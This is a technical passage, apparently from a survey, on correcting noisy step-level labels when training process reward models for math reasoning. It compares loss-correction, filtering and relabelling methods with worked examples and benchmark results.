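| Worked example | 0.55 | −0.09 | 3.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.33 | −2.23 | 4.43 | 3.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.22 | −1.89 | 8.10 | 3.99 |

To average out the noise on correct steps like this one, we would need about 13 times as many labels from the first completer as from the worked example's rater, and 21 times as many from the second. Natarajan and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained model can fall short of the best available one. The part of the bound that reflects the model's flexibility grows in proportion to 1/J.

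The proof for the corrected loss requires the original loss to be bounded, and cross-entropy isn't. As the predicted probability that a step is correct approaches 1, the corrected loss for a label of "correct" falls towards minus infinity, so a network that can memorise its training labels can keep lowering its loss without limit by becoming more certain of them. Limiting how close the predicted probabilities can get to 0 and 1 prevents this.

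When only accept-or-reject decisions matter, moving the decision threshold is a simpler correction. A PRM trained on the raw labels learns a + Jπ, the share of similar steps that the rater accepts, where π is the share that are truly correct. In the example, this equals 0.675 when half of the steps are correct, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.675 has the same effect as correcting the loss. Natarajan and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for losses that weight the two labels accordingly. Using raw scores doesn't change the ranking of single steps, but it can change the ranking of solutions when their step scores are multiplied. With raw scores of 0.95 for correct steps and 0.40 for wrong ones, a sound twenty-step solution gets 0.36, while a two-step solution with one wrong step gets 0.38.

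### Correcting the prediction

Forward correction leaves the labels alone and changes the PRM's prediction before comparing it with them. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, multiply the network's class probabilities by the rater's confusion matrix. For a step label, this gives the probability that the rater will say "correct":

a + Jp

A score of 0.9 becomes 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.895, and the losses for the two labels are 0.11 and 2.25, almost the same as before. The correction matters more for steps that the PRM scores low. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.455, which lowers the loss for a label of "correct" from 2.30 to 0.79. The loss is smaller because this rater accepts 40% of wrong steps, so a label of "correct" is weaker evidence that the low score is a mistake.

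If the rates are right, the network is flexible enough and there is enough data, the PRM that minimises the forward-corrected loss also minimises the ordinary loss on true labels. This guarantee is weaker than unbiasedness, which holds for every PRM and not only the best one. But the forward-corrected loss is never negative and doesn't require dividing by J, and it did better than the unbiased loss in Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and film reviews.

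A PRM trained with forward correction can still overfit. *Label Noise* (2023) points out that noisy labels limit how low the loss should go. In the worked example, even a PRM that predicts every true label with certainty would have an average forward-corrected loss of 0.29, because it can't predict the rater's random mistakes. A lower training loss is a sign that the PRM has started to memorise those mistakes. The paper's remedy is to set a minimum for the training loss.

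Neither correction does much for unusual steps. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu (2021) proves that when a network memorises its training labels, loss correction probably helps on items that appear many times but has a substantial chance of hurting on rare ones. A step that appears once has only one label, so there are no others to average it with. The forward-corrected loss is then lowest at p = 1 if the label is "correct" and at p = 0 if it is "wrong", just as it is without the correction. Few steps appear twice word for word, so both corrections rely on the PRM treating similar steps alike.

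### When the assumed rates are off by 0.1

Both corrections have the same best score. If the rater accepts a share A of a certain kind of step, that score is (A − a) / J, the formula that recovers a base rate from an acceptance rate. Using the wrong values of a and r gives the wrong score. The true rates in the table are a = 0.4 and r = 0.05.

| Truly correct | Rater accepts | True rates | a assumed 0.3 | a assumed 0.5 | r assumed 0.15 |
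|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | above 1 |
| 80% | 84% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 67.5% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.15 | below 0 | 0.00 |

When the formula gives a score below 0 or above 1, forward correction settles on a score of 0 or 1, but the unbiased loss has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it without limit. With the unbiased loss, overestimating a rater's error rates is therefore more dangerous than underestimating them.

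The problem is worse when the rater has a small J. For the completer with a = 0.58 and r = 0.20, steps that are correct half the time would score 0.66 if the assumed false acceptance rate were 0.1 too low, and 0.08 if it were 0.1 too high. Errors of this size are realistic because the earlier 200-step check estimated the false acceptance rate with a standard error of 0.08.

When the confusion matrix T is unreliable or nearly impossible to invert, Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing it with the matrix of a perfect rater. An equal mix would halve both error rates in the formula, making the correction too weak on average but much more stable.

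They also estimate the rates without any checked labels, by finding "perfect examples" that certainly belong to one class. If a step is certainly correct, the probability that the rater rejects it is the false rejection rate. This works when errors depend only on the true class. But the steps most certain to be correct are usually easy, such as 2 + 3 = 5, and a rater that never rejects those may often reject a terse inequality. The method would then underestimate both rates.

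*Peer Loss Functions*, a 2019 paper, avoids estimating label error rates. Its method subtracts from the usual loss a second loss, computed by pairing the model's predictions with labels from other, randomly chosen items. This penalises a model that agrees with the labels only because it predicts "correct" most of the time. The guarantee still assumes that label error depends only on the true class.

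### Losses that discount implausible labels

Another family of methods uses symmetric losses and does not require known error rates. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(correct) + ℓ(wrong) is the same for every score. Absolute error is symmetric because its two losses for a score p are 1 − p and p, which sum to 1. If labels flip at random with probability η, the expected absolute error is η plus (1 − 2η) times the loss on the true label. For η below one half, the same PRM therefore minimises the expected loss on both the noisy and the true labels.

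Absolute error trains slowly, because its gradient is no larger for a badly misjudged step than for a slightly misjudged one. Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise. If s is the probability that the PRM gives to the recorded label, the loss is

(1 − s^q) / q

Generalized cross-entropy approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals absolute error at q = 1. At q = 0.7, a label the PRM gives a probability of 0.1 has a fifth of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, and a label given 0.01 has a twenty-fifth. Symmetric cross-entropy has the same purpose and adds a multiple of the absolute error to ordinary cross-entropy.

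*Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) restates the conditions under which losses of this type tolerate noise. With two classes, symmetric and asymmetric noise rates must both be below one half. The proof for instance-dependent noise also requires that a model can fit the true labels perfectly and that no items are ambiguous.

The limit is easiest to explain with absolute error, which is lowest when the PRM gives each kind of step its most common label. If the rater accepts 40% of wrong steps at random, the PRM learns to reject them all. If it accepts 58%, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is estimated to do as a completer, the PRM learns to accept them all. Even at 40%, once more than 18% of a kind of step are correct, the rater accepts most steps of that kind, and absolute error pushes the PRM towards accepting all of them. These losses make the PRM confident in the rater's most common label for each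 kind of step, so they help only when that label is right.

### Dropping or rewriting suspicious labels

Small-loss selection relies on the observation that networks often learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a randomly mislabelled item tends to have a high loss early in training. The method trains only on the items with the lowest losses, and the share it discards equals the estimated share of wrong labels. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side and each picks the low-loss items that the other trains on, so that a network's mistaken choices don't directly affect its own training.

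In the worked example, the method can work perfectly if the PRM has learned to tell correct steps from wrong ones and predicts that the rater will accept 95% of the correct steps and 40% of the wrong ones.

| Step | Label | Out of 1,000 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "correct" | 760 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | "wrong" | 120 | 0.51 |
| Wrong | "correct" | 80 | 0.92 |
| Correct | "wrong" | 40 | 3.00 |

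Discarding the 120 labels with the highest losses removes all 120 mistakes and nothing else.

Now suppose that the rater's false acceptances are consistent. It always accepts the 40% of wrong steps that contain a certain kind of fluent mistake, and always rejects the other wrong steps. The overall rates haven't changed, but the PRM can learn that steps of this kind get the label "correct", and their losses become as low as those of sound steps. The selection still removes the 40 false rejections, but most of the other labels it removes are accurate, and it keeps at least nine-tenths of the false acceptances. If a careful human had labelled one of those fluent mistakes "wrong", that label would have a very high loss, and the method would discard it.

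Confident learning, by Northcutt and colleagues, looks for wrong labels more carefully:

1. Train models by cross-validation, so that each step's score comes from a model that didn't see its label.
2. Calculate the average probability of "correct" among steps labelled "correct", and of "wrong" among steps labelled "wrong". These averages are the two thresholds.
3. Count a step as confidently belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold, taking the more probable class if it reaches both.
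4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, remove the most suspicious ones and train again.

With the scores from the table, the thresholds are 0.90 for "correct" and 0.46 for "wrong". A wrong step labeled "correct" has a 0.60 predicted probability of "wrong", so the method flags it. The separate thresholds are an advantage over symmetric losses, because the method would still flag these steps if the rater randomly accepted 60% of wrong steps. Its guarantee assumes class-conditional noise and fairly accurate probabilities, and it also misses consistent mistakes. Cross-validation should also keep all solutions to a problem in the same fold. Otherwise a model may train on the rater's mistake in one solution and repeat it when scoring another.

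A developer can change a label instead of dropping it. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls it refurbishment to replace a label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's prediction. For step labels, Xie and colleagues substitute the PRM's score only if it differs from the label by more than a cut-off, then retrain.

This rule can reduce or increase label error, depending on what the PRM has learned so far. With a cut-off of 0.5 and the 40% rater, a wrong step has a score of about 0.4. The rule changes its mistaken "correct" labels from 1 to 0.4 and leaves the right ones at 0, so the average label for wrong steps falls from 0.40 to 0.16. If the rater instead accepts 58% of wrong steps, their score is about 0.58. The rule then keeps the mistaken labels at 1 and raises the right ones from 0 to 0.58, so the average rises from 0.58 to 0.82.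 The method has no general guarantee. Xie and colleagues justify it by arguing that, once an earlier filter has removed most of the noise, a strong disagreement is more likely to be a label error than a model error.

### Why instance-dependent noise cannot be undone

If error rates vary with the content of step x, the share of labels that say "correct" is

A(x) = a(x) + [1 − a(x) − r(x)] π(x)

The labels give us only A(x), but the right side of the equation has three unknowns. Suppose a rater accepts 70% of the steps that use a certain inequality. The steps could all be correct, with the rater rejecting 30% of them, or all wrong, with the rater accepting 70%. Or half could be correct, with a false acceptance rate of 0.45 and a false rejection rate of 0.05. More labels from the same rater would only make the 70% estimate more precise, and no loss function can determine from these labels alone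 which case is true.

*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that even when noise depends only on the class, the error rates are not identifiable without further assumptions. If acceptance varies between 40% and 95% across kinds of step, the rater may have the error rates in the worked example, or the rater may make no errors and the share of correct steps may vary over that same range. Patrini's assumption that perfect examples exist rules out the second explanation.

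*InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that instance-dependent error rates can be identified from three informative noisy labels per item, but not from two. The three labels must be conditionally independent, though, and votes from similar judges usually aren't.

A more recent approach assumes that errors come in a limited number of types. Ren (2026), in *MIND*, models an automatic labeller's confusion matrix for item x as a weighted average of K basic matrices:

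T(x) = ω₁(x) T₁ + … + ω_K(x) T_K

The weights add up to one and depend on the item. For steps, one matrix might describe a judge's performance on arithmetic and another its performance on arguments by cases. Five types would need only ten error rates. Ren proves that the matrices are identifiable, apart from their order, if some items clearly belong to each type and the labeller is right more often than wrong on those items. The last condition rules out the worst case for step labels, a type of mistake that the judge nearly always accepts. The algorithm also uses the model's own predictions in place of true labels when it estimates the matrices, so a model that has already learned the labeller's mistakes will underestimate them. Ren tests the method on photographs and three-dimensional scans of rooms, where error types such as "object edge" are easier to define than types of faulty reasoning.

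The condition that J be positive also becomes stricter. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires a(x) + r(x) to be below 1 for every x, so that the labels are informative about each kind of item, not just on average. The steps that every rater mislabeled in an earlier example break this condition, even though each rater's overall J was 0.55.

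### Evidence from labels written by language models

No benchmark appears to compare all of these methods on step labels, but several studies have tried them on other labels written by language models. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, trained a small text classifier on SemEval, where the task is to identify how two words in a sentence are related. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels. In every row except the last, roughly half of the training labels were wrong. The language models were shown no examples before labelling.

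| Source of labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated symmetric noise | 65.1% | 70.3% |
| Simulated instance-dependent noise | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3-70b | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 54.8% | 55.3% |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 49.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Rules written by experts | 84.1% | 79.0% |

Co-teaching helped a lot with simulated noise, but among the models' labels, it helped much only with GPT-4o's. It made results worse on labels from the experts' rules, whose mistakes are consistent by design. The gain was large even when the simulated noise was instance-dependent, so tests on simulated noise can overstate how well a method handles a model's labels. Simulated errors can vary with the input and still may not resemble the mistakes a model makes.

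The paper's own method did much better, reaching 64.3% on the Llama-3-70b labels. It finds candidate labels for a text by using texts with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). This suits topics and word relations better than proofs, because a true step such as "17 × 6 = 102" and a false one such as "17 × 6 = 112" would have very similar embeddings.

Named-entity recognition, the task of marking names in text, is a closer analogue to step labelling because each word gets its own label and most words get the same one. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) found that small models trained on a language model's labels scored within about three points of the language model, and 9 to 17 points below small models trained on clean labels. The small models had mostly learned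 to repeat the language model's mistakes. The next table shows F1 scores on four collections, averaged over three sets of labels for each.

| Training method | BC5CDR | NoiseBench | OntoNotes | Wikigold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.6 | 73.7 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 69.3 | 73.3 | 58.7 | 62.5 |
| One confidence filter for all labels | 64.4 | 73.6 | 56.9 | 62.4 |
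| Filter only for possible missed names | 70.7 | 73.5 | 59.5 | 63.1 |

Generalised cross-entropy made almost no difference. A single confidence filter for all suspicious labels often did harm, probably because words inside and outside names have different confidence levels. Filtering only one type of error worked better, and in 9 of the 12 label sets the best filter was one aimed at the most common type. For step labels, this suggests handling possible false acceptances and possible false rejections separately. But some clean labels are needed to find out which type is more common, and using both filters together removed too much data to be useful. When Merdjanovska and colleagues removed all the wrong labels and no others, the model did nearly as well as one trained on clean data, so the difficulty is finding the wrong labels.

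*NoiseBench* (2024) compares training curves for real labelling errors with those for simulated errors that depend only on the class. With simulated errors, models went through an early period in which they agreed better with the clean labels than with the noisy ones, and they learned the errors only later. Small-loss selection depends on this early period, which was absent with real errors because models started to fit them immediately.

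### How well do step labels fit?

The three sources of step labels meet the assumptions to different degrees.

| Question | Human labels | Rollout labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does error depend only on the true class? | No, but random slips come close | No, it varies with the completer's chance of success | No, it varies with the type of mistake |
| Are mistakes independent across steps? | No, if one choice of position sets every label | No, late detection causes runs of false acceptances | No for one-pass critiques; doubtful for separate calls |
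| Can the error rates be estimated? | Yes, with several votes and checked items | Yes, with a checked sample for each completer | Yes, with a checked sample; agreement alone is risky |
| Do wrong labels have high early loss? | Slips do; shared standards and gaps in knowledge don't | Unlucky failures do; frequent recoveries don't | Inconsistent verdicts do; consistent mistakes don't |

Human labels fit these methods' assumptions best on easy material, where most labelling mistakes are slips. On hard proofs, a PRM can learn how strict one labeller is about justification, so labels that reflect this strictness won't have a high loss.

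Rollout labels contain both random and systematic errors. When all eight continuations from a correct step happen to fail, the step is wrongly labelled "incorrect", and that label can have a high loss if the PRM scores the step as correct. Recovery from wrong steps causes systematic errors. In the earlier example, a wrong step with a 20% chance of recovery was labelled "correct" 83% of the time. A PRM that learns this rate gives the mistaken labels a loss of 0.18 and the right ones a loss of 1.8, so small-loss selection would remove the right ones.

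The number of successful continuations at least helps identify which labels are more likely to be wrong. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two quarter-size subsets of a rollout dataset for problems with images. Both had a far higher share of steps labelled "wrong" than the full dataset. The subset with an average success rate of 0.72 produced a better PRM than the one with 0.60, in which more of the "correct" labels rested on a few lucky continuations. Their theory assumes a constant flip rate for simplicity, though they acknowledge that the real rate depends on the step.

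A developer could therefore estimate separate error rates for each range of success rates and use them in the forward correction. This makes the class-only assumption more plausible within each range but requires more checked steps. If 40 checked wrong steps are split evenly over four ranges, the standard error of a false acceptance rate near 0.4 rises from 0.08 to 0.15.

Dependence between steps doesn't bias the corrected losses, because the expected value of an average is the same whether or not its terms are related. But it does reduce the amount of evidence the labels provide. If mistakes on any two steps of a ten-step solution have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the ten labels reduces noise only as much as averaging 2.7 independent ones. Guarantees that treat every step as an independent sample are therefore too optimistic.

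Judge labels fit these methods' assumptions worst on the steps where accuracy matters most. A judge that accepts a false identity that looks familiar will probably accept it in every solution where it appears, and the PRM will learn to accept it too. The next table applies these findings to each method.

| Method | Human labels | Rollout labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased loss | Usable if the rates are known | Too variable at the low J measured so far | Usable for strong judges, on average rates only |
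| Forward correction | Good fit for slips | Best with separate rates by chance of success | Corrects the average; misses consistent mistakes |
| Symmetric and generalised cross-entropy | Helps with slips | Harmful where recovery is common | Little gain expected |
| Small-loss selection, co-teaching | Removes slips | Removes unlucky failures, keeps recoveries | Keeps consistent mistakes |
| Confident learning | Good for choosing labels to recheck | Same strengths and limits as small-loss selection | Finds inconsistent verdicts only |
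| Relabelling with the PRM's predictions | Reasonable if most similar steps have right labels | Only after removing most false acceptances | Reinforces consistent mistakes |

Forward correction can also handle dependence between steps if it is applied to first-error positions. The PRM's step scores imply a probability for each position, and a displacement matrix like the one in the three-step example converts these into probabilities for each possible rater report. If the PRM gives a 90% probability that the first error is at step 2 and 10% to "none", that matrix predicts a report of step 1 with probability 9.5%, step 2 with 54.5%, step 3 with 18.5% and "none" with 17.5%. A late report of step 3 then has a loss of 1.69. Without the correction, the loss would be infinite because the PRM gives step 3 zero probability. This version treats a run of false acceptances as one late report, and it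 needs only a few error rates. It can't correct a delay that the checked sample doesn't reveal, and no published PRM appears to use it.

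## Which corrections have worked on step labels?

Teams that correct step labels have mostly designed their own methods, nearly all of them for rollout labels. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources, which gives an idea of how much a model could gain from better labels. The rollout labels and the labels from the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, covered the same solutions.

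| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | OlympiadBench: flawless passed | OlympiadBench: error located | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 860,000 | 40.1 | 41.3% | 12.7% | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 97.1% | 24.7% | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 87.3% | 35.7% | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels (PRM800K) had the best overall F1 with less than a third of the data. Its labels covered only MATH problems, yet it also did best on the two Olympiad-level portions. PRM800K's solutions came from a different model, so label quality may not explain the whole difference. The rollout-trained PRM had the highest F1 on GSM8K (74.0), where the completer could solve most problems, but it rejected more than half of the flawless solutions on OlympiadBench.

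### Why best-of-8 accuracy hardly changes

In the best-of-8 test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions and scores a point if that solution's final answer is right. The column above shows the average over seven problem sets, and the three sources rank in the opposite order to their F1 scores.

The PRMs have little room to differ on this test. At least one of the eight answers was right on 74.7% of problems, and the most common answer was right on 66.2%, which beat all three PRMs. On GSM8K the PRMs scored 96.9% or 97.0%.

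The test also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. A PRM can lose a point if it marks down a flawed solution with a right answer and chooses one with a wrong answer instead. Rollout labels suit the test better because they estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels located the error in only 1.2% of the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench that have right final answers, while the PRM trained on human labels located it in 28.2%.

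Some public PRMs behave much like outcome reward models. Four of the public ones the team examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. A correction can therefore improve step labels a lot without changing best-of-8 accuracy, so ProcessBench is the better test of whether it worked.

### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering to reduce label error. They kept a solution only if the rollout labels and the 72-billion-parameter judge's labels marked the same step as the first error, or if neither set marked any error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

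This method relies on a stronger outside model, so it adds new supervision as well as removing noise. Training on the filtered data worked only as well as training on the judge's labels, so the judge may account for most of the improvement over rollouts. The rollouts still provide a second check on the labels. The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5, while the judge scored 61.2.

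Filtering removes false rejections more effectively than false acceptances. Suppose two raters make independent mistakes, each with a false acceptance rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 5%. If we keep only the steps on which they agree, the false rejection rate falls to 0.3%, but the false acceptance rate falls only to 31%. When only one rater catches a wrong step, the filter discards the step instead of correcting its label. Wrong steps that both raters accept stay in the data, labelled "correct".

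The filter could also leave mostly one kind of label, but when Gan and colleagues used it on solutions to the task of writing software tests, 53.9% of the 69,400 surviving step labels were "correct".

### Hard labels win only after filtering

Hard and soft rollout labels did about equally well on Zhang and colleagues' three million unfiltered samples. On the 1.5 million left after filtering, hard labels were clearly better on both ProcessBench and best-of-8. The team argues that noise had hidden the difference in the unfiltered samples.

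The filter also favours hard labels because it compares them with the judge's verdicts. A hard label that passes is probably right, but the filter doesn't change the soft labels. If two of eight continuations from a correct step succeed, the step's hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.25, which is too low once the judge has confirmed the step. Without a judge, those two successes might be lucky recoveries from a wrong step. Li and colleagues found that steps labelled "correct" after very few successes tend to act like flipped labels in training.

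### SCAN: correcting rollout labels without a judge

Ding and colleagues wanted to clean rollout labels without a stronger model. Their method, SCAN, uses the completer's self-confidence, which is its success rate on the whole problem, in two ways. It first selects the problems on which rollout labels are most reliable, and later adjusts the labels themselves:

1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems. The share with right answers is its self-confidence on that problem.
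2. On high-confidence problems, every step of a right-answer solution gets the label "correct" without further sampling.
3. For wrong-answer solutions to those problems, the same model writes eight continuations from each step in turn, stopping at the first step from which none succeeds. This is the detected error.
4. The detected error gets a label of 0. The two steps before it get soft labels, and all earlier steps get a label of 1.

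The soft labels allow for the tendency of rollouts to detect errors late. If c is the share of continuations that succeed from a step, and SC is the self-confidence, then

soft label = min(c / SC, 1)

Suppose the completer solves a problem 75% of the time, and the numbers of successful continuations from five steps are 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0. Hard labels would be 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. SCAN's labels are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0, so the fourth step is no longer labelled as definitely correct.

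Dividing a step's success rate by self-confidence, the completer's success rate on the whole problem, corrects for the completer's weakness. A completer that solves a problem half the time will succeed from a sound step about half the time, and the division turns that 0.5 into 1. The division also makes labels from different completers more comparable. But if a completer recovers from a wrong step as often as it solves the whole problem, the wrong step is also labelled 1.

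With 101,000 samples, the method produced a PRM that scored an F1 of 56.8, close to the 56.5 from human labels. Adding samples from two more completers, for 197,000 in total, raised the F1 to 59.1. The labelling needs about 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollouts.

The paper's headline rise from 19.9 to 59.1 includes whatever the model gained from training on step labels at all, because 19.9 is the score of the PRM's base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, when prompted to find errors without any training for the task. The ablation is the fair comparison because it trains on the same data with and without the corrections. Both the soft labels near the error and the division by self-confidence helped, though the paper shows this only in a graph. In a separate experiment on about 100,000 samples, SCAN's denoising raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, had filtered the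 data in both cases, so the gain of 8.3 points comes from the denoising.

SCAN's PRM is also much too strict on hard problems. It passed only 47.8% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. It located more of the errors (44.2% against 35.7%), but its F1 on OlympiadBench was still lower. Its higher average F1 comes from GSM8K and MATH. The PRM has probably learned to predict the completer's success, which is low on Olympiad problems even when every step is sound.

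SCAN also doesn't correct hidden errors in solutions that reach the right answer. When Ding and colleagues added synthetic problems to the training data, the PRM got much worse. They suspect that many of those problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers. Adjusting for self-confidence can't fix a rollout label based on a wrong reference answer.

### Discounting continuations that repair the step

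Xie and colleagues addressed false acceptances by having a model judge check whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If one did, the continuation counted as a failure. They then applied the usual hard-label rule to the revised outcomes. In the earlier example, a continuation that factors 481 as 13 × 37 would no longer support the claim that 481 is prime.

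The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is an outside model but no larger than the completer or the PRM. It judges steps poorly, with an F1 of 32.6 in a comparison by Sun and colleagues. Noticing that a continuation retracts an earlier claim is easier than finding the mistake unaided, which may be why a weak judge can still help.

The correction raised the PRM's average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. (The accuracies in the paper's table imply about 47 for the second figure.) It also made the labels agree better with human ones overall. If half of the steps were correct, as assumed earlier for these data, the false acceptance rate of labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct fell from 32% to 17%, but the false rejection rate rose from 35% to 44%. The judge must have discounted many continuations from sound steps. It may, for example, have mistaken double-checks for repairs. A judge that looks for explicit corrections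 will also miss the silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues observed.

### Relabelling with the PRM's own scores

Xie and colleagues next applied the relabelling rule described earlier, in which the PRM's score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a cut-off. Three rounds, with cut-offs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, raised F1 from 44.3 to 57.4 without using an outside model at this stage. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 74.7% to 75.9%, almost the same as the 75.8% from taking the most common answer.

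Relabelling risks reinforcing the PRM's own mistakes. With a cut-off of 0.1, an original label of "correct" survives only if the PRM gives the step at least 0.9, so by the last round the PRM's scores have largely replaced the rollouts as the source of the labels. The paper's argument for relabelling depends on filtering having removed most of the noise, but for the completer that the team used, filtered labels agreed with human ones on only 69% of the steps checked. That is a lot of noise, although the checked steps may have been harder than the training data.

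The ProcessBench results are better evidence than the argument. People labelled ProcessBench, so a PRM that only became more confident in its mistakes wouldn't be expected to improve on it, and this PRM improved after every round. Relabelling must have helped on balance, though it could still have strengthened some kinds of mistake while removing others. People could test this by checking a few hundred of the changed labels, sorted by type of error.

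A similar method failed badly in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The baseline PRM trained on human labels for a fifth of PRM800K and reached an F1 of 56.6. A second PRM trained on the same labels plus many solutions without step labels, which it labelled itself. It marked a step "correct" if it scored the step at least 0.9 and "wrong" if at most 0.1, and ignored the rest. Its F1 was 2.1, which means that it either located almost no errors or passed almost no flawless solutions.

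This PRM began labelling at the start of training, before it had learned to recognise errors, and the new solutions had no existing step labels to constrain its output. Xie's PRM trained on filtered labels before it relabelled any. The failure therefore shows that a confidence threshold can fail badly as the only safeguard, but not that relabelling can't work. Best-of-N accuracy, averaged over several values of N, fell only from 69.1% to 66.1%, so it would have given little warning of the collapse.

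### Choosing uncertain solutions and steps

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, used a model's uncertainty to decide what to label. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. From 32 solutions to each problem, they kept the two most uncertain solutions with right answers and the six most uncertain with wrong answers.

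For a solution with a wrong answer, the procedure starts at the step where uncertainty rises most and samples continuations from there. If these do worse than attempts from the start of the problem, it labels that step and everything after it "wrong". Otherwise it moves to the step with the next-largest rise. The next table compares PRMs trained on 40,000 solutions each.

| Solutions chosen by | Error located by | ProcessBench, average F1 |
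|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Binary search for the first error | 40.7 |
| Uncertainty | Largest rise in uncertainty | 40.3 |
| Low similarity to one another | Largest rise in uncertainty | 36.7 |
| Uncertainty | Random position | 23.5 |

Choosing uncertain solutions added 3.6 points. Using uncertainty to locate the error didn't improve accuracy, but it required checking 52% fewer steps than the binary search. Neither use of uncertainty requires a stronger outside model.

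Han and colleagues also report that the search needed to check only 1.3 to 1.5 steps per solution, and take this as a sign that uncertainty locates errors well. But continuations from any step after a mistake tend to fail, so the search may stop well past the first error. The method also labels every step "correct" in a solution that reaches the right answer. Choosing the most uncertain of these solutions probably brings in more hidden errors, whereas SCAN favors high-confidence problems.

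### Training without step labels

Another way to avoid noisy step labels is to train only on final answers. To soften its crude starting labels, Sun and colleagues' FreePRM divides its probability three ways, among "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for steps it is unsure about. For a step labelled correct, the loss is

−log(p_right + b × p_buffer)

where b is 1 with probability p_buffer and 0 otherwise. If the PRM gives "right" 0.2 and "buffer" 0.5, the loss is 0.36 when the buffer counts and 1.61 when it doesn't. Making b random stops the PRM from putting everything in the buffer. The last step, whose label is the most reliable, has no buffer and gets three times the weight.

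FreePRM, which uses no outside model, reached an F1 of 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a PRM trained on rollout labels for the same dataset. Most of the gain seems to come from the last-step weight. With 20% of the data, F1 was 28.5 with neither the random buffer nor the last-step weight, 34.3 with the buffer alone and 49.1 with both. But the results are erratic. Doubling the data to 40% lowered F1 from 49.1 to 41.7, so differences of a few points between versions mean little.

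*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) derives step rewards from a model trained to predict whether whole answers are right. Each step's reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference model. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. This could mean that outcome labels are enough, or that those step labels add little information about outcomes. Two public PRMs built this way, both called EurusPRM, scored only about 31 on ProcessBench in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

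Jia and colleagues also train on outcomes, assuming that a right answer means every step is correct. To test how much this assumption matters, they replaced 5% to 20% of the correct solutions in their training data with flawed ones labelled correct, and report that the method remained robust. That range includes the rate of hidden errors in ProcessBench's MATH solutions, but not the much higher rate in its Omni-MATH solutions.

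The unsupervised method of Gadetsky and colleagues doesn't use final answers either. It has no stronger teacher, because the same model provides the training signal and becomes the PRM. Its best-of-8 results were competitive with those of PRMs trained on human labels. The method avoids a collapse like the one above partly by rewarding the PRM for spreading its predictions over several error positions.

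Gan, Zhou and colleagues' main method combines human step labels with outcome labels. For each step, their PRM estimates a probability α that the step breaks valid reasoning and a probability β that it repairs invalid reasoning. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ

The final answer trains the last of these probabilities directly and the earlier ones through it. This raised F1 from 56.6 to 65.8. Adding the outcome label at the last step without the chain of probabilities gave 61.5, so the chain accounts for about half the gain. The final answer's influence on earlier steps fades quickly, because each step multiplies the effect of earlier ones by 1 − α − β, which had a median of only 0.092. The method doesn't correct noisy labels, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model helped select its outcome data.

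*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) also uses new labels from a capable outside model. This teacher is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. The PRM learns to predict how confidently the teacher routes each step, so it could give a high score to a wrong step that the teacher routes confidently.

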